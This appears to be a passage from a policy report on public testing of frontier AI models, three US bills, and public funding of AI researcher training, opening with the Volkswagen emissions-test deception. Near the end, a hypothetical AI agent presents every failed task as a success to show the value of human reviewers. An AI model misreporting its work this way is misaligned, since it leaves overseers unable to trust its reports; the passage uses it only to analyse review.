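Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. A non-profit group paid for the work under a contract worth less than $100,000. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, after regulators threatened not to certify its new diesel models.

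The case suggests that AI testers should study records of real use as well as run tests, which would require access that developers do not normally give. It also supports both sides of the argument about public testing. An independent test cheap enough for a charity to fund found what the company had hidden, but the company confessed only when a public body threatened to stop its sales.

Testing is therefore better suited than most public roles to an industry that spends so much, at least in terms of cost and the need for independence. The current American arrangement does not make full use of either advantage. It resembles the FAA's reliance on Boeing more than the FDA's review of drugs, because the government learns mainly what developers agree to show it.

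### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which is yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would do the testing and what a developer would have to prove.

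| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Requirement before release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Models must meet government safety standards |

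The MONITOR Act is closest to drug approval, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the government agreed. The FRONTIER Act relies more on private verifiers. An earlier version would have licensed them, and Fathom, a group that supports the bill, says the government could have revoked the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. The threat of losing a licence would be useful, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that it also matters whether the developer chooses and pays the verifier.

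The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside AI companies, where they could examine models before the companies used them, even internally. This would do most to solve the problem of access, but it would need many more skilled staff than CAISSI has. Companies would face civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Hashim and colleagues regard it as the strongest of the three but criticise its timing, because most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

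None of the bills would settle the dispute over independence just by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, because the president can fire the commerce secretary at will. A requirement to publish test results, with secret details removed, would probably do more to settle it.

### The four questions for testing

Doctors can trust the FDA's judgement of a drug more than the maker's own, and the ALLHAT trial answered a question that no drug maker wanted to ask. Public AI testers can supply an outside judgement, along with classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that companies mostly lack. But as long as the American results stay secret, they can help the government and the developers but not the people who buy or use the models.

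A private firm could test AI models at a profit, and several organisations already test them. But a firm can't easily be independent of a company that pays it to judge its product. The public contribution may therefore be to choose, pay and check private testers, and to reserve tests involving official secrets for government staff.

Speed is a serious problem. The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review in about ten months, and the ALLHAT trial took eight years. The June order allows at most 30 days' access to a model before its first outside release. DualChem appeared 20 months after Scale and the government announced their partnership. A public tester can keep up only if it prepares its tests before a model arrives and continues testing after release.

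Governments can test products while spending far less than industry does. The most ambitious costing for CAISSI is $84 million a year, and a law could make developers pay for much of it through fees, as drug companies do. The larger obstacle is legal, because funding alone doesn't give a tester the right to see a model that its developer wants to keep private.

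## Training researchers

Public testing and standards bodies struggle to find skilled people, and AI companies compete for the same ones. A government can add to the supply by funding university research, because the grants also pay for the students who do much of the work. Established American companies seem to have gained more from these students than from universities' published papers. AI companies now hire most new AI specialists, but their models are starting to do the tasks on which junior researchers learn.

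### What students learn from a grant

A professor who wins a research grant usually spends part of it on doctoral students. The money covers a student's living costs and often tuition, and the student works on the project for several years. The resulting paper describes the method that worked, but the student also knows which methods failed, which readings came from a faulty instrument and what to try when the standard procedure breaks down. Kealey thinks people gain this tacit knowledge only by doing research. A company can acquire some of it by hiring the student.

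*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Arifur Rahman, who finished a doctorate on the wiring inside chips at MIT in December 2000. The chip company Lattice hired him the next year, and from 2002 he filed a series of patents there before moving to other chip makers, including Intel. More than 100 patents, some owned by IBM and Texas Instruments, cite a paper connected with his dissertation. Those companies could read the paper, but Lattice, as his employer, could also ask him why a design was not working.

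*Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* reports that the federal government is by far the largest supporter of American doctoral training in science and engineering. The paper's evidence suggests that each extra student the government funds adds about one PhD graduate. Shvadron (2024), in *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, put the gain at 80 graduates for every 100 dissertations funded. Public money therefore appears to displace few scholarships from universities or companies, because the number of graduates would not have risen if it had only replaced them.

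Companies have less reason to pay for this training, because the graduate can leave. Suppose a firm spends $500,000 to train a researcher who will then be worth $1 million more than their salary to any employer. If the firm expects to keep only 40 per cent of those it trains, its expected gain from each is $400,000, which is $100,000 less than it spent. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that trainees can pay for such general skills by accepting low wages, as doctoral students do. But few students could also pay for a laboratory, or borrow against an uncertain career in research.

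### Chip engineers

American chip companies founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) in 1982 to pay for university research and train future engineers. In 2022 it ran a programme worth about $90 million a year that involved more than 3,000 academic researchers, 27 companies and three US government agencies, according to Georgia Tech. That budget was less than 0.25 per cent of what American chip companies spent on R&D in 2019. GrantForward, a directory of research funding, lists more than 1,200 SRC-sponsored students and more than 500 projects.

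Those totals don't show how many students joined chip companies, or how many would have done so without SRC. Ian Buck's career is one example of what a graduate can take to an employer, though it doesn't show what usually happens. At Stanford, Buck worked on Brook, a programming language that let people use graphics chips for general calculations. DARPA was one of the project's sponsors. Buck joined Nvidia in 2004 and led the development of CUDA, the software that researchers later used to train neural networks on Nvidia's chips.

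SRC also shows that companies will share the cost of training when they all need similar people. Even so, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Roundtable Summary Report* (2018) urged more federal spending on chip research to draw students into the field, and easier immigration for foreign graduates. The request is weak evidence of a shortage, because the industry would benefit from having more engineers whose training it had not paid for. But it does suggest that companies value research grants partly as a way of recruiting.

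### Papers, patents and people

Arora and colleagues tested how established companies respond to three products of public science: scientific papers, PhD graduates and inventions, measured by university patents. This is hard to test because a promising technology can attract public and private money at the same time. If governments and companies spend more on batteries after a breakthrough, a simple comparison will make it look as though public research caused the private spending.

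Arora and colleagues therefore looked for changes in public funding that had nothing to do with technology, and found them in congressional politics. House and Senate subcommittees draft the budgets of federal agencies. Research budgets tended to be larger when a subcommittee had more Democrats and when its majority party had a smaller lead. A narrow majority may have to fund the other party's priorities to pass a budget. The researchers used these two measures to predict each agency's research budget, which excluded changes that followed technology or business demand.

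The predicted budgets affect some companies more than others. Suppose 70 per cent of a company's papers are in chemistry and 30 per cent in physics, and the Energy Department supports 20 per cent of all chemistry papers and 40 per cent of all physics papers. If the department's predicted budget rises by $1 billion, the company's exposure rises by (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4) × $1 billion, or $260 million. For a company whose scientists publish only in a field where the department supports 2 per cent of papers, exposure rises by $20 million.

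Arora and colleagues used a similar calculation for university patents, based on the technologies in which each company held patents. For graduates, they used a language model to compare the summaries of 771,023 American dissertations with those of company patents, then traced which agencies had funded the students' supervisors. The sample covered 3,372 American companies listed on the stock market between 1986 and 2015.

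#### What companies did

An increase of one standard deviation in the number of relevant PhD graduates raised a company's patents by 53 per cent, while an increase of one standard deviation in university patents lowered the company's patents by 51 per cent. But the supply of relevant graduates varies so much between companies that one standard deviation is about one and a half times the average supply, far more than a government could add in a few years. The table converts the main estimates into the effect of a 10 per cent increase on an average company.

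| Company outcome | 10% more relevant PhD graduates | 10% more relevant university patents |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | +3.5% | −2.6% |
| Scientific papers | +1.5% | −1.7% |
| Eminent scientists employed | +0.6% | −0.4% |
| R&D spending | +2.2% | −2.0% (not quite statistically significant) |

An increase in university papers had no detectable effect on companies' patents, papers or research spending, and only a slight effect on how many eminent scientists they employed. Companies apparently used public science mostly when it reached them through researchers or inventions.

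University patents also lowered companies' stock-market value relative to their assets. Arora and colleagues infer that start-ups were using the patented inventions to compete with these companies, because the companies' value should have risen if they had mainly bought the inventions for their own products.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The same laboratories produce papers, graduates and patents, so their effects are hard to separate. When the researchers estimated the effect of graduates alone, a 10 per cent increase in graduates raised company patents by about 2.2 per cent instead of 3.5 per cent, and the effect of university patents roughly halved.

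The finding on papers is weaker than it looks. Arora and colleagues matched dissertations to companies one at a time but sorted papers into only 25 broad fields, such as chemical sciences, which may have hidden the influence of particular discoveries. They also looked for a response the following year, which is too soon for many of the gains from public research to appear. *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited* (Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari, 2025), a review of the wider literature, concludes that universities affect the economy through knowledge as well as through training and technology transfer.

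Companies near the technological frontier, the closest parallel to leading AI developers, gained more from trained people than other companies did. The increase in scientific papers from extra PhD graduates was about 40 per cent larger at these companies, and the decrease from university patents was less than half as large. The effects on the companies' own patents were even more favourable but are less reliable, because the study counted a company as a frontier firm in any year when it obtained many novel patents.

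The effect of graduates on patents was about a third larger for chip and electronics companies than in the comparison industries. This is better evidence for the value of training chip engineers than a count of SRC's students.

#### The journal version and the missing start-ups

*Management Science* accepted a revised version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, in 2026, according to Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026). Its abstract keeps the findings on graduates and patents but makes a more cautious claim about papers. It reports little "direct contemporaneous response" on average, and stronger effects in the life sciences and near the frontier. The 2023 abstract went further, questioning whether public science was a public good at all. The newer wording fits the evidence better, because a company that ignores a paper this year may still use it ten years from now.

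Both versions cover only companies listed on the stock market. Kolev, Haughey and colleagues (2022) report in *Of Academics and Creative Destruction* that start-ups have commercialised a growing share of research from leading American universities since 2000. When a university patent leads an established firm to cut its research, a start-up may be hiring the people and doing the work instead. The fall in the table is therefore a loss to established firms, but not necessarily to the economy.

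The omission matters for AI because OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in December 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, could not have appeared in a sample of listed companies that ends in 2015. AI researchers also usually share their methods in papers and free software rather than patents. The finding that papers have little effect may not apply to companies whose founders came from research and read the papers themselves. But start-ups may not make up for everything that established firms stop doing. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, found that patents had become less likely to build on novel science, and that this decline accompanied large firms' withdrawal from research.

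### Where new AI researchers go

Companies hire about two-thirds of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. The yearly numbers come from Stanford HAI, which uses a survey of computing departments. The table leaves out the few graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other kinds of work, and the government figures were calculated by subtraction.

| Year | Companies | Universities | Government | Company share |
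|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 67% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Nearly all the growth since 2022 went to universities. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of an academic brain drain, but the figures cover only new graduates, not professors who leave. They also leave out the many people who build AI models but studied physics or mathematics. On average, 73 per cent of American departments answer the survey, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Stanford HAI's broader count of degrees in AI-related software subjects gives about 6,000 PhDs in 2024.

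Public training is doing its job when a graduate joins a company. Karnes, writing for the Council of Graduate Schools, reports that across all subjects only about a third of people with PhDs work in universities. The share in AI was close to that in 2024.

### When departures damage training

Universities need to keep only a small share of their PhD graduates to maintain their teaching staff. Suppose 100 professors each produce one PhD graduate every two years, and four professors retire each year. Universities then need four of the 50 new graduates each year, or 8 per cent. If companies also hire away six professors a year, universities need ten, or 20 per cent. A third of new AI PhDs took university jobs in 2024, so universities seem to be keeping enough of them, even if some of those jobs were temporary.

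Experienced academics are harder to replace than new graduates, who may need several years to win grants and learn to supervise. Companies often want the people who already do both well. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites research showing that a growing number of established academics have moved to AI companies. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left universities between 2004 and 2018, students at those universities went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the professors who left were tenured or had worked at leading universities. Their preferred explanation is that the students had learned less about AI.

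Their study cannot show that a departure was a loss overall, because it does not count what the professors achieved at their new employers. Google, for example, quickly put Geoffrey Hinton's work to use after he moved there. Hinton also kept a post at Toronto, an arrangement that lets a university keep some of a supervisor's time.

Students who leave before finishing their doctorates reduce the next cohort of researchers more directly. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes a student with no professional experience who dropped out of a doctorate at the University of Chicago for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Such offers are not typical. Ngo (2026) reports in *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* that employers expected to pay new computer science PhDs an average of $121,667 in 2026, about 13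 per cent less than two years earlier. Since a few companies are paying very large sums for a few people while average pay is expected to fall, the damage to universities probably depends more on who leaves than on how many.

### Cuts and visas since 2025

American policy has put more pressure on doctoral training than company recruitment has. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, says federal agencies have cancelled existing grants and slowed new ones since early 2025, even though Congress provided enough money. The government also tightened the vetting of foreign students and began revoking student visas. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications for the H-1B visa, which skilled foreign workers commonly use.

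Foreign students make up a large share of those training to work in AI. Stanford HAI reports that 55 per cent of those who earned PhDs in AI-related software subjects in 2024 were not US residents. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that the number of new doctoral students in computer science fell by 15 per cent in 2025.

The Computing Research Association also found that international applications for computing PhDs rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic ones from 4,444 to 6,419, so lack of interest does not explain the fall. The figures suggest that universities had plenty of applicants but admitted fewer of them, or that some could not come. They can't show whether the new visa measures put students off, because most people hoping to start in autumn 2025 would have applied before the measures were introduced.

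Current students have also become more pessimistic. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists soon after the changes began. The share who said they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. People may misremember their earlier plans, and many will not act on their new ones. AI researchers also have better-paid alternatives at home than biologists do.

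Listed companies did more research when there were more relevant PhDs to hire. This result counts against the argument, reported in Undark (2025), that fewer doctoral students would do little harm because a master's degree is enough for most jobs outside universities. People who make this argument also say that universities have too few permanent jobs for their PhD graduates. They are right about that, but they treat a university career as the purpose of a PhD.

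The country that trains a scientist benefits even if the scientist later leaves. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the publications of American PhD graduates from 1980 to 2024. Between 20 and 30 per cent of those in AI left the country within 15 years. Across all fields, about 70 per cent of the patent citations to work that emigrants had published before leaving came from American-owned patents, compared with 50 per cent for their later work. The new host country's share rose from 2 to 10 per cent. The United States therefore lost some of the benefit of a scientist's work when the scientist left, but it would have lost more by not admitting the student.

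### AI and the work of junior researchers

AI may reduce the demand for the people these grants train. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the share is uncertain, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such fast growth.

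In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46 per cent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. Success rates in October ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that delivers models to users.

Many of these are tasks a supervisor might give a student or a new employee. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $528,000 over 220 working days, several times the cost of a doctoral student. A company that spends so much on AI assistance can afford junior staff, but will hire them only if they add something the models don't.

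*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. The survey measured expectations rather than jobs, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. But expectations matter for training, because students who see no future in a field are unlikely to spend five years learning it.

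### People who can judge the results

Demand for people who can judge research may hold up better than demand for people who carry out routine parts of it. Suppose an AI agent attempts 1,000 tasks, succeeds at 460 and presents every failure as a success. If a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the failures, 54 get through and about 11 per cent of the accepted work is wrong. If the reviewer catches only 60 per cent, 216 get through and the share rises to 32 per cent. Many real failures are obvious, but the example shows why a good reviewer can be worth more when AI produces more work.

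This advantage may not last. If the agent succeeded at 950 tasks, only 20 of the 970 results accepted by even the weaker reviewer would be failures, or about 2 per cent. AI models can also review one another's work, and a computer can check a formal proof without human help. People would still have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether a test measures what its designers intended. Nobody knows how long they will do this better than models, and a training policy should not assume that they always will.

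For now, the two kinds of demand conflict. Researchers usually learn to judge experiments by running many themselves, including bad ones. A company that replaces its junior staff with AI saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of experienced reviewers appears years later and also affects its rivals. Each company therefore has too little reason to train the reviewers they will all need. Universities could fill part of the gap by changing how they train students, for example by testing whether they can find errors planted in AI-written studies.

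Governments need such people even if companies eventually need fewer. An official deciding whether a model is safe cannot simply accept the developer's assessment, or one produced by the developer's model. But government employed only nine of the new AI PhDs counted in 2024, and NIST's AI testing centre has had trouble keeping its staff. Training more people would not solve this by itself, because most would still take better-paid jobs elsewhere.

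A government can pay for training in return for a period of public service. The NSF's CyberCorps programme does this for cybersecurity students, who must work in government for about as long as their scholarship lasted. This works only if agencies have jobs for the students when they graduate. In 2025 some CyberCorps graduates struggled to find federal posts because of hiring freezes. An AI version would need guaranteed positions, and probably higher pay for those who stay after their required service.

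### The four questions for training

Public grants supplied companies with people who could do research and use research done elsewhere. These people are the clearest benefit of university science for established firms, and companies near the frontier gained the most from them. AI companies still recruit heavily from universities, though they may soon want fewer new graduates and place more value on those with unusually good judgement.

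A company can train researchers, but it can't stop them from leaving. Firms can share the cost of training, as chip makers do through the Semiconductor Research Corporation, and AI companies already run some fellowships. Firms have much less reason to train people who will work for a regulator or check company claims, so public money adds most when it pays to train those people.

The main weakness of training researchers is the time it takes. Someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2026 will probably finish in 2031 or 2032, but OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Broad training in statistics and experimental method should stay useful for longer than skill with any particular model. Short courses and fellowships for people who already have research experience would produce AI testers much sooner than new doctorates would.

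Training researchers takes far less money than the industry spends. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year, 1,000 extra students would cost $100 million a year, or about one day of Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure. If their doctorates take five years, they would add about 200 graduates a year, or 160 at Shvadron's lower rate, to the 442 in the 2024 count. More graduates would also ease the upward pressure on scientists' pay that Goolsbee identified. Universities would still need enough experienced supervisors.
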